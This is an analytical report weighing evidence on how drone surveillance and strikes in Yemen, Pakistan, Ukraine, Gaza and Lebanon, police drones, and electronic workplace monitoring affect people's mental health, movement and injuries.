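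The biggest gap in Alkarama's survey is that it included no village without drones for comparison. During the survey the Houthis, a rebel movement from northern Yemen, were advancing on Sana'a, and by September they had taken key sites there. More than half the country also lived in poverty, so without a comparison village it is hard to separate the effects of drones from those of war and poverty.

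Alkarama compared people who had lost close family with people who had not, and found similar symptoms in both groups. Among men, 100% of the bereaved and 94% of the others had distressing memories or dreams. Among women, 100% of the bereaved and 95% of the others startled easily. Alkarama concluded that merely living under drones does as much psychological damage as losing a relative to one.

That doesn't follow. Poverty and the approach of civil war affected both groups. A question that nearly everyone answers yes to can't reveal a difference between groups. The people who had not lost close family still lived where strikes had killed people they knew, including a teacher in Qawl, so they had experienced more than surveillance. The subgroup percentages fit a sample in which about half the adults had lost an immediate relative, which would make these villages very different from most places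 drones fly over.

Men were a partial exception to the pattern. Those who had lost a relative were more likely to feel on guard and startle easily, although at least half of the other men had these symptoms too. For men, bereavement seems to have added to the effect of living in the village.

Alkarama expected critics to say that PTSD is a normal reaction to war. It answered that this suffering came from a policy the US could change. That is a fair moral point, and Alkarama also built a legal argument on it, but it doesn't show how much of the distress would remain if the drones left. The survey suggests that many people in these two villages were badly distressed and were afraid of drones.

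In an earlier study, Peter Schaapveld, a forensic psychologist from London, assessed people in Yemen over eight days in February 2013. Alkarama's summary gives the share with PTSD as 92%, but the passage it quotes from Schaapveld's own briefing gives 71% and adds that virtually everyone had some psychological disorder. The quoted figure is safer to use. But Alkarama doesn't say how many people he saw or how he found them, so neither percentage can be generalized to all Yemenis.

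### Kherson and Gaza

Newer evidence comes from wars in which drones are cheaper and far more numerous. Since July 2024, Russian forces have repeatedly used drones to kill and injure civilians along the Dnipro river in Ukraine's Kherson province, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces’ drone attacks against civilians* (2025). JURIST's *UN investigators* (2025) reports that the UN commission behind that finding put the deaths at roughly 150 by May 2025. By September, the commission had found attacks on civilians along more than 300 kilometres of the river. The United Nations' *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure* (2025) describes places near the front as unliveable.

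The drones are mostly short-range, and their pilots can follow one person on a screen and attack within seconds. A resident told investigators that drones came at any hour, day or night, according to the United Nations. The Washington Examiner's *UN report accuses Russia of crimes against humanity in Kherson drone strikes* quotes the phrase "permanent climate of terror". Russia does not recognise the UN commission.

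The Kherson evidence is stronger than the earlier testimony. The commission interviewed 117 women and 109 men and mapped 247 incidents, according to Euromaidan Press (2025), so women could give their own accounts rather than relying on their husbands and sons. It also found that the attacks amounted to forcible transfer, meaning that they drove people from their homes. Leaving home is stronger evidence of fear than a yes on a questionnaire. But the investigators chose witnesses to establish crimes, not to measure mental health. The Kherson evidence is also less informative about surveillance than the Waziristan evidence, because drones in Kherson attack so often that people have little experience of being watched without being attacked. Residents also face danger from shelling.

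Surveillance drones were in constant use in Gaza before October 2023, according to *Gaza*, an article by five doctors (Mamode, Fernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026). During the war drones also delivered explosives, and they kept flying after the ceasefire. The doctors expect this to slow psychological recovery. That is plausible, since a person who has seen drones kill will hear the same sound differently afterwards. But the prediction is a single remark in an article about kidney patients, with no measurements to support it.

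Measuring how much of the distress in Gaza comes from drones would be very hard now, because the war has killed more than 71,000 people and displaced over 80% of the population. During the ceasefire, 463 Palestinians died in the months before the doctors wrote. A survey that had followed the same families since 2022 might have shown what changed when the drones overhead began to drop explosives.

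### Would another kind of war be worse?

Supporters of drone strikes can accept most of this testimony and still argue that drones do less harm than the alternatives. Without US drones, villagers in Pakistan might have faced shelling, heavier bombing or a ground offensive.

The death tolls give this argument some support. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted between 2,562 and 3,325 people killed by drones in Pakistan from 2004 to September 2012, including 474 to 881 civilians. The tribal areas had about 3.1 million people, so roughly one in 1,000 died in a strike, though the share was higher in North Waziristan. In Gaza, which had 2.4 million people before the war, about one in 34 has died since October 2023. Judging only by these numbers, a family would prefer the drone campaign, but the two wars differ in much more than their weapons.

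Fear may not be proportional to the death toll, however. Shelling often comes in bouts and is worst near a front line, so people can sometimes move away or rest between attacks. The drones over Waziristan stayed for years and left few periods that felt safe, the condition that made people most anxious in the laboratory. But shelling can also be unpredictable, and it destroys far more homes. A study comparing similar families under drones and under artillery could show which frightens people more, though none seems to exist.

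The argument also depends on drones replacing something worse. Alkarama argues that drones make force so cheap and safe for the country using them that it carries out strikes it otherwise would not. Where that is true, drone strikes should be compared with peace or policing. Whether drones replace something worse probably varies by place. A ground invasion of rural Yemen was never likely, whereas the Pakistani army did fight in the tribal areas. In Kherson, civilians have had to live with both drones and shelling.

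There is too little clinical research to settle the question. *Psychological Dimensions of Drone Warfare* (2017), a review of the field, found few psychological studies and noted that much of the discussion came from organizations with a stake in defending or condemning drones. In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) still describe the evidence on targeted communities as limited. They mention signs of higher PTSD rates among Ukrainians exposed to drone attacks, but those people have also lived through a full-scale war.

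Most studies look at drone operators. A large study that Xue and colleagues cite found that 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. Civilians who live under drones are harder to reach, and researchers do not yet have a validated questionnaire for them. In Yemen, some researchers have used phone records to study how people react to a strike without asking them.

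## Is it the watching or the threat of attack that does the harm?

Villagers in Waziristan and Yemen lived under aircraft that watched them and might also kill them. To find out how much the watching and the threat of attack each contribute to the harm, researchers need to study people who face only one of them and people who face neither.

| | Threatened with force | Not threatened with force |
|---|---|---|
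| **Watched** | Waziristan, Yemen, Kherson, south Lebanon: interviews, a flawed survey and phone records | Towns with police drones: public hearings and focus groups, but no health measurements |
| **Not watched** | People near bombings or shelling: some surveys, and phone records from five attacks in Yemen | Ordinary towns: many health surveys, but apparently none that serves as a comparison for drones |

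Suppose average distress is 9 points among people who are both watched and threatened, 5 among those who are only threatened, 3 among those who are only watched, and 2 among those who are neither. Watching alone then adds 1 point and the threat alone adds 3, but the two together add 7. The extra 3 points come from the combination, so watching adds 4 points among people who are also threatened. This combined effect could be large with armed drones, because their crews watch people to decide whom to attack.

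Most of the research covers people who are both watched and threatened. Alkarama's comparison of bereaved and unbereaved villagers doesn't separate the effects of being watched from those of being threatened, because both groups lived under armed drones.

### Phone records from Yemen

The best measurements of how civilians react come from Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*. They analysed over 12 billion calls and texts by about 6 million subscribers to a Yemeni phone company between January 2010 and October 2012. Each record shows the time and, from the phone towers involved, roughly where the two people were, but not what they said.

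News reports and other public sources list 108 US strikes in Yemen during that period. The researchers left out 34 in rural areas without phone coverage and studied the other 74. They counted subscribers as exposed if they made a call within 15 miles (24 km) of a strike around the time it happened. To estimate how far each of these people travelled in a day, they added up the distances between the towers in consecutive records.

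They then ran an event study, in which they lined up all the strikes so that each fell on day 0 and compared movement on the days before and after with movement on day −2. They also allowed for fixed differences between strikes, so that a district where people always travel far would not distort the result. This method can show that strikes caused the change only if nothing else that would make people move happened at the same time. Movement was steady in the week before strikes, and the strikes did not coincide with al-Qaeda attacks or known US ground operations.

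On the day of a strike, exposed people travelled 6.5 km farther than at baseline, a rise of 24%. Three weeks later they were still travelling 2.5 km farther per day. About 4,500 people, or 5% of those exposed, left the area for at least 24 hours. Half of them were home within five days, but roughly a quarter stayed away for over a month.

People left even though nearly 90% of the strikes had no reported civilian casualties. A strike near the town of Ja'ar in March 2012 killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and no civilians, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, a summary by the same researchers. About one in 20 people nearby left within a day. But a month after a strike that killed ten civilians, about 41 more people were still away than after a strike that killed none. The average for all strikes was about 14.

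The reaction was much the same early and late in the campaign, so people don't seem to have got used to the strikes.

Part of the 24% may come from how the researchers measured movement. Calls near the Ja'ar strike rose by 75% in the first ten minutes, and *The effect of drone strikes on civilian communication* (Christia, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2021) had already reported local spikes in calls after strikes. When a phone makes more calls, more of its locations are recorded, so it can seem to have travelled farther. This would not explain why some people stayed away for a month.

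Bertolotti and colleagues also looked at five attacks that did not involve drones: a factory explosion, a bombing of the presidential palace, two other bombings and a gun attack on a police academy. These were deadlier than the average drone strike, but only 1.7% of the people exposed to them left, and nobody stayed away for more than 30 days. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing people who are watched and threatened with people who are only threatened. It suggests that drone strikes drive out three times as many of the people exposed to them.

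The two groups were probably quite different, though. Judging by the published figures, people near drone strikes normally travelled about 27 km a day, compared with 5 to 9 km for people near the other attacks. People who travel that much may find it easier to leave, and some may have been passing through when the missile hit. Drone strikes also peaked in 2012 during Yemeni government offensives, which could have driven people out in the weeks after a strike. On the day of the attack, three of the five other attacks raised movement by a larger percentage than drone strikes did. The difference in how many people left is suggestive, but it can't be attributed to surveillance.

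### Harm that was there before the strike

The bigger limitation is that the study measures the effect of strikes, not of having drones overhead. Suppose again that average distress under armed drones is 9 points, and that a strike raises it to 12. Comparing the day of the strike with two days earlier gives an effect of 3 points whether the drones had caused all of the original 9 points or none of them, because the comparison subtracts any harm that was already there. To measure that harm, researchers would need to know when drones were present, including on the many days when they did not fire.

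Phone records also don't show why people left. Bertolotti and colleagues suggest that people feared another strike, but they offer this as one of several possible reasons, alongside the reputation that drones had acquired in Yemen. *Hidden Costs of Precision* calls this fear the "most compelling explanation". The laboratory experiments with unpredictable shocks make that explanation plausible. But the main evidence cited for it is a study of militants in Pakistan, who moved around less because of drones, whereas civilians in Yemen moved more. Fear could have both effects, since a militant may hide while a family flees. A family might also leave to be with worried relatives.

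### Israeli flights over Lebanon

Lebanon is a better place to study the effects of being watched without being attacked. Israeli aircraft flew over the country regularly between the 2006 war and the one that began in October 2023, usually without firing.

The artist Lawrence Abu Hamdan and two colleagues compiled a log of these flights, AirPressure.info. They used 243 letters from Lebanon to the UN Security Council, which gave each flight's time, duration, type and route, according to Middle East Eye's *Lebanon*. The log lists 22,111 aircraft from 2007 to 2021, L'Orient Today reports. Of these, 13,102 were drones and 8,231 were fighter aircraft, according to Arab News' *Lebanese civilians ‘suffer harm’ from flights by Israeli spy planes and drones*.

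The flights add up to 3,098 days, or eight and a half years, which the project described as aircraft "continually occupying the sky", according to The Jerusalem Post. That overstates how much of the time aircraft were overhead, because two aircraft flying for the same hour count as two hours. The figures are also inconsistent, since 22,111 flights at the reported average of 4 hours 35 minutes would total about 4,200 days. The average may leave out flights whose duration nobody recorded.

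The letters came from one side in the conflict, but UN peacekeepers keep a separate count. One of their reports from before the 2023 war listed 550 violations of Lebanese airspace, 87% of them by drones, and 2,057 hours of flight, according to The Jerusalem Post's *U.N. calls on Israel to halt daily violations of Lebanese airspace*. These reports appear three times a year, so the flight time averages about 17 aircraft-hours a day.

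Nobody seems to have matched these logs with measurements of residents' health. Press reports suggest that memories of war caused much of the distress. In August 2024, when Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah were again at war, the psychologist Mia Atoui told The National (2024) that mock raids and sonic booms were especially distressing because people remembered the 2006 war. A helpline she co-founded received more calls in the week of the booms. Sonic booms are not a form of surveillance, so this distress must have come mainly from the noise, the memories and the fear of a wider war.

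The New Arab's *Buzz of Death* describes the sound of drones over Lebanon as a nuisance that became a symbol of fear during the 2024 war. Israel had already been watching Lebanon from the air for years, which suggests that the violence caused the change rather than the watching. But drones also flew more often during the war, and nobody measured the fear before and after.

Some people in Beirut object to the watching itself. Ali Salman, who owns a convenience store, said it was "one of the worst feelings" to know someone was watching him in his own home (*Fears of renewed conflict loom large*, Khaleej Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). He also said that when a drone was overhead, he kept thinking about his wife and son at home. By then, Israeli airstrikes had killed hundreds of people in Lebanon since the ceasefire of November 2024. The drones over Beirut were mainly for surveillance,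 but many were armed. *Why have Israeli drones been flying low and intensely over Beirut* (Jadah, 2025) reports that when drones flew low over the city for days in October 2025, residents feared Israel was about to step up its attacks.

*An Automated Occupation in South Lebanon* (Hage Ali and Najem, 2025) reports that some people in south Lebanon change the subject from politics when a drone appears, and avoid using their mobile phones. One drone reportedly ordered a woman to stop in the street so that it could search her bag. Another entered a family's home, and its operator asked if they were drinking Nescafé. These people have reason to worry about what a drone can see and hear, whether or not it fires. But Israel was also carrying out daily attacks, and a drone with a loudspeaker publicly accused a local engineer of working with Hezbollah, which he denied. People who avoid talking about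 politics near a drone may therefore be trying to protect their privacy or their lives.

Israel invaded Lebanon again in 2026. *Drones Reported Overhead in Beirut as Israel Continues South Lebanon Strikes* (Ditz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Israeli drones were over Beirut while aircraft and artillery struck the south. The years between the 2006 and 2023 wars are therefore much more useful for studying surveillance without attack, though people who remembered 2006 could never be sure the aircraft would not fire.

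### Police and civil drones

Police drones in the United States are closer to a case of watching without the threat of attack, since they generally carry no weapons. In "drone as first responder" programmes, police send drones to emergency calls, often before officers arrive. By February 2026, more than 1,000 US public safety agencies, including fire departments, had cleared a regulatory hurdle for such programmes, according to *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026), a Techdirt reprint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Many of them have not started flying. EFF notes that AI increasingly automates the flights, so one operator can run several drones at once.

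In California, a 2021 law requires local officials to approve police drones at public hearings, and residents have used these hearings to object. Police want to use drones for everyday patrols as well as emergencies. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) reports that residents worry about warrantless searches and how much data police keep. These complaints are about privacy and power, unlike the terror and sleeplessness that people describe in Waziristan. But the hearings may not reveal such distress, because they attract arguments about policy and someone who lies awake because of a drone may not want to tell the council.

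Police drones also pose some threat. They can lead armed officers to a person, which may matter most to people who already fear the police. DroneXL (2024) reports that California's governor vetoed a ban on armed police drones in 2024, arguing that police sometimes need robots that can use less-lethal force. A drone sent to emergency calls is also a much weaker form of surveillance than one that circles over the same village for hours, so even if police drones turned out to be harmless, constant patrols might still do damage.

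In *‘You Wouldn’t have Your Granny Using Them’*, Boucher (2015) asked people with no particular knowledge of civil drones what they thought of them. He ran three focus groups in Manchester and one in Milan, with about eight people in each. Participants did not know the topic until the session began, so people with strong views on drones had no special reason to come. When he asked for first impressions, participants across the four groups mentioned military drones only three times and never criticised them directly. Some thought of "big brother", and many worried that criminals or stalkers would use drones to spy on people. Whether they found a drone acceptable depended on who was flying it and why.

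Some of the Manchester participants said that CCTV had already taken so much of their privacy that drones would make little difference. Nobody in Milan said this. The Manchester participants may have adapted without much harm, or they may have given up on something they still valued. The focus groups can't show which is true, and they are weak evidence about health effects because participants were mostly imagining drones rather than living under them.

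The contrast with Waziristan suggests that the threat of attack is the main cause of the most severe fear. Residents of places where drones have killed people describe terror and leave their homes, while people elsewhere mostly talk about privacy, nuisance and misuse. But the comparison is between armed drones that stayed for years and short police flights or imagined drones, so it doesn't show how people would react to unarmed drones that watched them all day.

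### Separating the camera from the noise

Noise makes it harder to tell whether the watching or the threat of attack does the harm. *Effect of noise and green space exposure on depression, anxiety and stress* found higher levels of anxiety and stress among people in Lebanon who were exposed to noise in the afternoon. The study looked at noise in general, so a loud drone might have a similar effect even without a camera. Khaleej Times reports that Mohamed Choucair, a DJ in Beirut, found the sound of drones so annoying that he recorded more than 200 hours of it and turned it into a musical instrument.

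The noise also tells most people that a drone is there. A silent drone might cause less distress simply because nobody notices it, even if it films just as much. To measure the effect of being watched, researchers would therefore have to tell people about the camera rather than let them infer it from the sound.

Chula Vista, a city near San Diego, would be a good place to start because its police publish the drones' flight paths and the reason for each call, though they have refused to release the video, according to The Marshall Project (2023). A drone on its way to a robbery passes over many unrelated homes. Researchers could regularly ask residents about their mood and sleep, without mentioning drones, and compare each person's answers on days with and without a flight overhead. They should leave out people near the robbery, who may be upset about the crime. This would show whether the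 flights affect people, but not whether the cause is the camera or the noise.

An experiment could separate the harm done by watching from the harm done by the threat of attack. In a region with no history of drone attacks, researchers could randomly assign neighbourhoods to one of four conditions for six months.

| | Residents can hear the drone | Residents cannot hear the drone |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera on** | Watching and noise | Watching only |
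| **No camera** | Noise only | Neither |

Residents would know which condition they were in and could inspect the drones to check that those without cameras had none. Researchers could compare the rows to measure the effect of being watched and the columns to measure the effect of noise. People who know about a camera might report more distress because they think they should, so researchers should also record sleep with wristbands and count how many people use parks or attend public meetings. Repeating the measurements each month would show whether any effect faded.

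Such an experiment would need about 390 people with cameras overhead and 390 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, if everyone's answers were independent. But neighbours tend to give similar answers. With 50 people from each neighbourhood and a modest correlation of 0.02 between neighbours' answers, the experiment would need about 780 people in each group, or 32 neighbourhoods in all. Getting consent would be difficult, because a drone can't easily avoid filming people who refuse.

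Researchers could not ethically assign people at random to live under armed drones, so they would need another way to study what watching adds to an existing threat. They could use the Lebanese flight logs to apply the event-study method to phone records or helpline calls from before 2023, with day 0 as the day flights resumed after a quiet period. This would measure the effect of the drones' presence rather than of strikes.

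Israel may have sent more aircraft when tensions were high, and the tension itself could have upset people. Bad weather can help separate the effects of the flights from those of the tension. UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon, notes that winter weather can limit flights, so some quiet days would have been unrelated to politics. Because rain also affects mood and travel, the study should compare districts under the usual flight paths with districts that had the same weather but few flights. Comparing places that Israel bombed in 2006 with places it did not would then help show how much of the reaction depends on past violence.

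## What does electronic monitoring do to workers?

Monitoring at work carries no threat of a missile strike, so its effects are easier to separate from the fear of violence, although workers can still lose a bonus or a job over a bad score. In dozens of studies comparing monitored and unmonitored workers, the monitored workers are on average slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied, and they don't seem to perform better. The link with harm looks much stronger where employers use monitoring to speed people up or punish them, but most of that evidence comes from surveys.

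### How researchers pool the studies

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. Researchers first convert every result to a common scale (Morris, 2023), because one study may report the gap in stress scores between two groups while another reports the correlation between exhaustion and the amount of monitoring. If two groups of equal size differ by *d* standard deviations, the equivalent correlation is *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so a gap of 0.2 standard deviations becomes a correlation of about 0.1.

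The next step is to decide how much weight to give each study. Suppose a study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.30 and a study of 900 finds 0.05. Weighting them by size gives an average of about 0.08. This treats both studies as measuring the same effect, but monitoring may affect pilots and typists differently. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between settings, so one common version gives small studies more weight. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.18, the average of these two studies rises to 0.16. Two careful teams can therefore get different averages from similar studies.

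### What the two meta-analyses found

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) covers 94 samples with 23,461 people. Monitored workers were more stressed, whatever the kind of monitoring, and there was no evidence that they performed better. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was open and less invasive.

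An earlier version with 73 samples, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), found an average correlation of 0.19 between being monitored and stress, after correcting for imprecise questionnaires. The link appeared whether employers tracked the task or the person, and whether they collected data constantly or from time to time. But no study it included had measured stress under monitoring meant only to help workers improve. Only four samples covered monitoring for safety or administrative purposes, and the confidence interval, from −0.04 to 0.37, included zero. The evidence that monitoring is stressful was therefore weaker for the kinds that workers might welcome.

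*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples and got similar results. It also looked at misconduct, such as wasting time online or mistreating colleagues.

| Outcome | Samples | Pooled correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
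| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Misconduct | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The correlation between monitoring and stress varies widely across settings. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.18. If they follow a bell curve around the average of 0.11, monitoring would go with less stress in about one setting in four, and the correlation would be above 0.3 in about one in seven.

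The correlation between monitoring and stress also varied by setting, from 0.16 in workplaces to zero in laboratories. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies underestimate the effect. This is plausible, because in one of the experiments undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, with no wages depending on the result. When laboratory volunteers had to give a speech to a panel that was judging them, their cortisol did rise.

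However, almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, in which researchers decided who was monitored. This makes them the best evidence of cause and effect, but they used the mildest monitoring. The workplace studies covered serious monitoring, but almost none were experiments, so it is hard to tell what the monitoring caused. If employers mainly monitor jobs that are already stressful, for example, these studies overestimate the effect. Monitoring probably causes some of the 0.16, but nobody knows how much.

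The same problem affects one of the most striking results, that the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 where it did not. All 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, and three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. Because the comparison is largely between laboratories and workplaces, it is not good evidence that employers should switch the feedback off.

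Both meta-analyses also rely on old studies. Half of the studies Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in laboratories or call centres. They provide little evidence about software that reads every message or sets a worker's route.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means for 1,000 workers

Suppose an employer monitors 500 of its 1,000 workers, and 100 of the 500 unmonitored workers (20%) are highly stressed. A correlation of 0.1 between monitoring and stress means that average stress is about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the monitored group. If stress scores follow a bell curve in both groups, about 130 of the 500 monitored workers (26%) would be highly stressed.

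| | Monitored | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| Highly stressed | 130 | 100 |
| Not highly stressed | 370 | 400 |

If monitoring causes the entire difference of 30 people, extending the system to the unmonitored workers would make about 30 more people highly stressed. Most monitored workers would not be highly stressed, and most of those who were would have been even without monitoring. Monitoring accounts for only 1% of the variation in stress across the workforce.

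Whether 30 people is a lot depends partly on how long the stress lasts. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects probably have severe consequences, because many people spend hours a day under monitoring for years. They could be right, but their argument assumes that the effect persists or builds up. If people get used to being monitored, the 30 might be mostly recent recruits. Neither meta-analysis can establish whether the effect lasts, because too few studies follow workers over time.

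### Why surveys show a wider gap

Surveys often make monitoring look more harmful. California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026), a policy brief from a research centre on workers' health, cites a 2023 American Psychological Association finding that 56% of monitored workers feel stressed at work, compared with 40% of unmonitored workers.

The survey gap looks much larger than the effects in the meta-analyses partly because the numbers are expressed differently. On the same assumptions as before, a correlation of 0.1 would turn 40% into about 48%, so the survey's gap of 16 percentage points is about twice what the pooled average implies. A later survey found a smaller gap. In 2024, 51% of workers who knew they were monitored felt tense or stressed on a typical day, compared with 38% of the rest (American Psychological Association, 2024). That corresponds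 to a correlation of about 0.16, which is what Siegel and colleagues found in workplaces.

The remaining difference may be due to confounding by job type. In a hypothetical company, 60% of the 1,000 warehouse workers and 40% of the 1,000 office workers are stressed, and monitoring has no effect on either group. If the company monitors 800 of the warehouse workers and 200 of the office workers, a survey would find stress in 56% of monitored workers (480 in the warehouse and 80 in the office) and 44% of unmonitored workers (120 and 320).

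Real employers do not divide their staff so sharply. In the 2024 APA survey, 55% of manual workers said they were monitored, compared with 44% of office workers. At those rates, the gap in the same example would be only about two points. Broad job type therefore explains little of the difference, but jobs within each type vary a lot. A call-centre agent and an architect both work in offices, but the agent is likely to be monitored more, have less freedom and deal with angrier customers.

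The surveys also rely on workers' beliefs about whether they are monitored. Someone whose employer secretly logs their keystrokes counts as unmonitored, which probably makes the gap between monitored and unmonitored workers smaller. But a worker with a hostile manager may be both stressed and quick to suspect monitoring, which makes the gap larger. In APA's 2023 survey of 2,515 workers, 51% of monitored workers felt micromanaged, compared with 33% of the others, according to Newswise's *Worries about artificial intelligence surveillance at work may be connected to poor mental health*. Monitoring software may cause that feeling, or controlling managers may be the ones who buy it. APA warned in 2024 that its data cannot show that monitoring causes the bad feelings associated with it.

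Many monitored workers also see advantages. In the 2024 survey, 69% said that monitoring helped protect their safety and 58% that it improved their experience of work. Among those monitored, 77% of senior managers said it improved their experience, compared with 47% of front-line workers. The two groups may have different systems in mind, such as a building pass for a manager and a timer for a front-line worker, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that they react differently to the same system.

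### Pressure, autonomy and privacy

The averages don't explain how monitoring might cause distress. Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024), in *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move*, investigated this with a national sample of 3,508 Canadian workers. They asked people how much surveillance they felt they were under so that they could cover every occupation, including those where workers don't use scanners or headsets.

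Workers who felt more watched were more distressed, and job pressure, reduced autonomy and privacy violations accounted for the whole association. The researchers tested this with mediation analysis, which multiplies the associations along each path from surveillance to distress. If each extra point of perceived surveillance goes with 0.2 more points of job pressure, and each point of pressure goes with 0.3 more points of distress, the path through pressure is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The researchers calculated the paths through autonomy and privacy the same way, and found no association between surveillance and distress left over after accounting for all three.

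This fits Karasek's job demand-control model and suggests an employer could reduce distress without removing all monitoring. But the analysis cannot establish which came first, because someone under pressure for other reasons may become more aware of the cameras.

Surveillance was associated with lower job satisfaction through the same three problems, but it also had a direct association with higher satisfaction that offset this. Some workers may feel safer, or think that records make their evaluations fairer. An employer that looked only at satisfaction scores might see no change and miss a rise in distress.

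For *Digitalisation in Craft Enterprises*, Scheepers, Angerer and Dragano interviewed people in craft firms that used satellite tracking in work vehicles and apps that recorded hours and locations. More than half of the employees interviewed described stress from being watched by employers and customers. One said he was always being confronted with how long a job had taken and whether someone else had been faster. Managers thought the same records helped employees, who could use them to justify a bill to a difficult customer.

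Workers may respond better to monitoring when employers are open about it. In The Dais' *Monitoring remote work in Canada*, 72% of monitored remote workers who had full written information about the monitoring trusted their employer, compared with 54% of those who had less. Only 30% had received full information. Trust was also higher among workers who felt they had some control over the monitoring (69% versus 50%). In the 2020 analysis by Ravid and colleagues, openness had a correlation of 0.24 with good attitudes. Employers that explain their monitoring may be better employers in other ways too, so publishing a policy might raise trust by much less than 18 points. It is also unclear whether openness reduces stress, since only two of the studies in that analysis had tested this.

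### Safety benefits and injuries

Electronic monitoring affects workers' health in ways other than stress. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a September 2025 report, drew on interviews with 11 organisations and 122 studies from 2020 to 2024. GAO selected the studies from an initial 249, excluding 67 as irrelevant and 60 as not rigorous enough.

Of the 36 studies on physical health and safety, 13 found that monitoring can warn workers of a problem. Sensors in a steering wheel, for instance, can detect signs of sleepiness or heart trouble. Thirteen found that monitoring can lower the risk of injury, and four found that it can raise that risk.

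The counts of 13 and 4 are not directly comparable, because several of the 13 studies seem to test equipment rather than count injuries. One describes an antenna for tags that track workers on dangerous sites, and another checks whether wearable sensors are feasible on construction sites. These studies suggest that monitoring could prevent accidents, but a warning helps only if the worker can stop. Two studies appear on both lists because they found that monitoring can either reduce or increase injuries, depending on how employers use it.

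The findings on mental health were mostly negative. Of 38 studies, eight found that constant surveillance harms mental health, and six found that secrecy about monitoring does. Two found that workers feel safer when monitoring is meant to protect them. Representatives of trade associations told GAO that monitoring can reassure people who work alone in remote places. GAO also noted that few of the studies used clinical measures, so most of this evidence concerns what workers report rather than diagnosed illness.

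Monitoring can cause injuries when it is used to set the pace of work. If a packer's target rises from 100 items an hour to 120, the time for each item falls from 36 seconds to 30. The packer may have used those six seconds to fetch a step stool or bend their knees before lifting. A scanner counts the items but doesn't record whether the packer lifted them safely.

The best national data on this come from *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024), a July 2024 survey of 1,273 US workers.

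| Share of workers who | Productivity monitored all the time | Never monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Work faster than is healthy or safe | 46% | 15% |
| Feel anxious at work | 53% | 41% |
| Had a work injury in the past year | 9% | 4% |
| Had an injury that needed medical attention | 7% | 2% |

The gap in pace is much larger than the gap in anxiety, so a study that measured only stress would miss much of what monitoring may do. The link with injuries remained after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for worker and workplace characteristics, including industry and occupation, with adjusted injury rates of 9.6% and 5.2%. But only about 7% of the sample, roughly 90 people, had been injured, so these rates are uncertain. Jobs within the same occupation can also differ in how dangerous they are, and the more dangerous ones may be monitored more.

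The purpose of monitoring seemed to matter a great deal. Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used it for discipline, 57% worked too fast, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. Where workers said that monitoring was meant to protect their health or improve their performance, Hertel-Fernandez found no link with unsafe pace or injuries. This is some of the best evidence that the harm depends on what employers do with the data. However, workers were describing what they thought the purpose was, and someone who has been hurt while rushing to meet a target is unlikely to say that the system is there for their health.

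### Warehouses and delivery apps

Warehouses and delivery platforms use software to manage workers more extensively than other employers do. Amazon is the best-studied case, and Hertel-Fernandez summarises the evidence. The Washington Post found that injury rates at Amazon's warehouses were well above those at other companies' warehouses, and that monitoring might explain some of the difference. In a survey of nearly 1,500 Amazon workers at more than 400 sites, respondents reported many injuries, pressure to work unsafely fast and more monitoring than in other jobs. A labour agency in Washington state concluded that Amazon's practices, including productivity tracking, forced people to work at unsafe speeds, but a judge later cleared the company.

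This evidence makes it likely that the pace of work contributes to injuries at Amazon. It is harder to say how much the monitoring adds. A warehouse could set punishing targets with a clipboard and a stopwatch, although it would need many more supervisors to enforce them minute by minute. An employer could also keep the scanners, which it needs to track parcels, but stop using them to time workers.

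The pattern extends beyond Amazon. In the national survey, 47% of people whose tasks were always assigned by a computer said they worked too fast, compared with 15% of those whose tasks were never assigned that way. The injury rates for the two groups were 10% and 5%, respectively. Hertel-Fernandez also cites a survey of call-centre workers in the United States and Canada, which found that those under more intensive automated management had worse emotional health and lower job satisfaction.

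Delivery drivers and other platform workers may never meet a manager. One researcher told GAO that apps can set delivery times that don't account for traffic, the address or the driver's physical condition, and that drivers then take risks to keep up. GAO lists a study of delivery workers in New York City among those that found a higher risk of injury. Another study found more depression among platform workers whom apps tracked constantly. But most platform workers are paid by the job, so they would have a reason to hurry even without tracking, and their unstable incomes could explain some of the depression.

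Secrecy adds to the problem. Workers report feeling powerless when they don't know what data an algorithm collects or how it uses them, according to the US CDC's *Algorithms and the Future of Work*. *When resilience backfires* (2026) suggests this is because people stay on guard when they expect to be assessed unfairly by standards they don't understand. The people who had to wear tracking sensors described much the same thing. Experiments have directly tested whether workers would mind less if a human supervisor made the same decisions.

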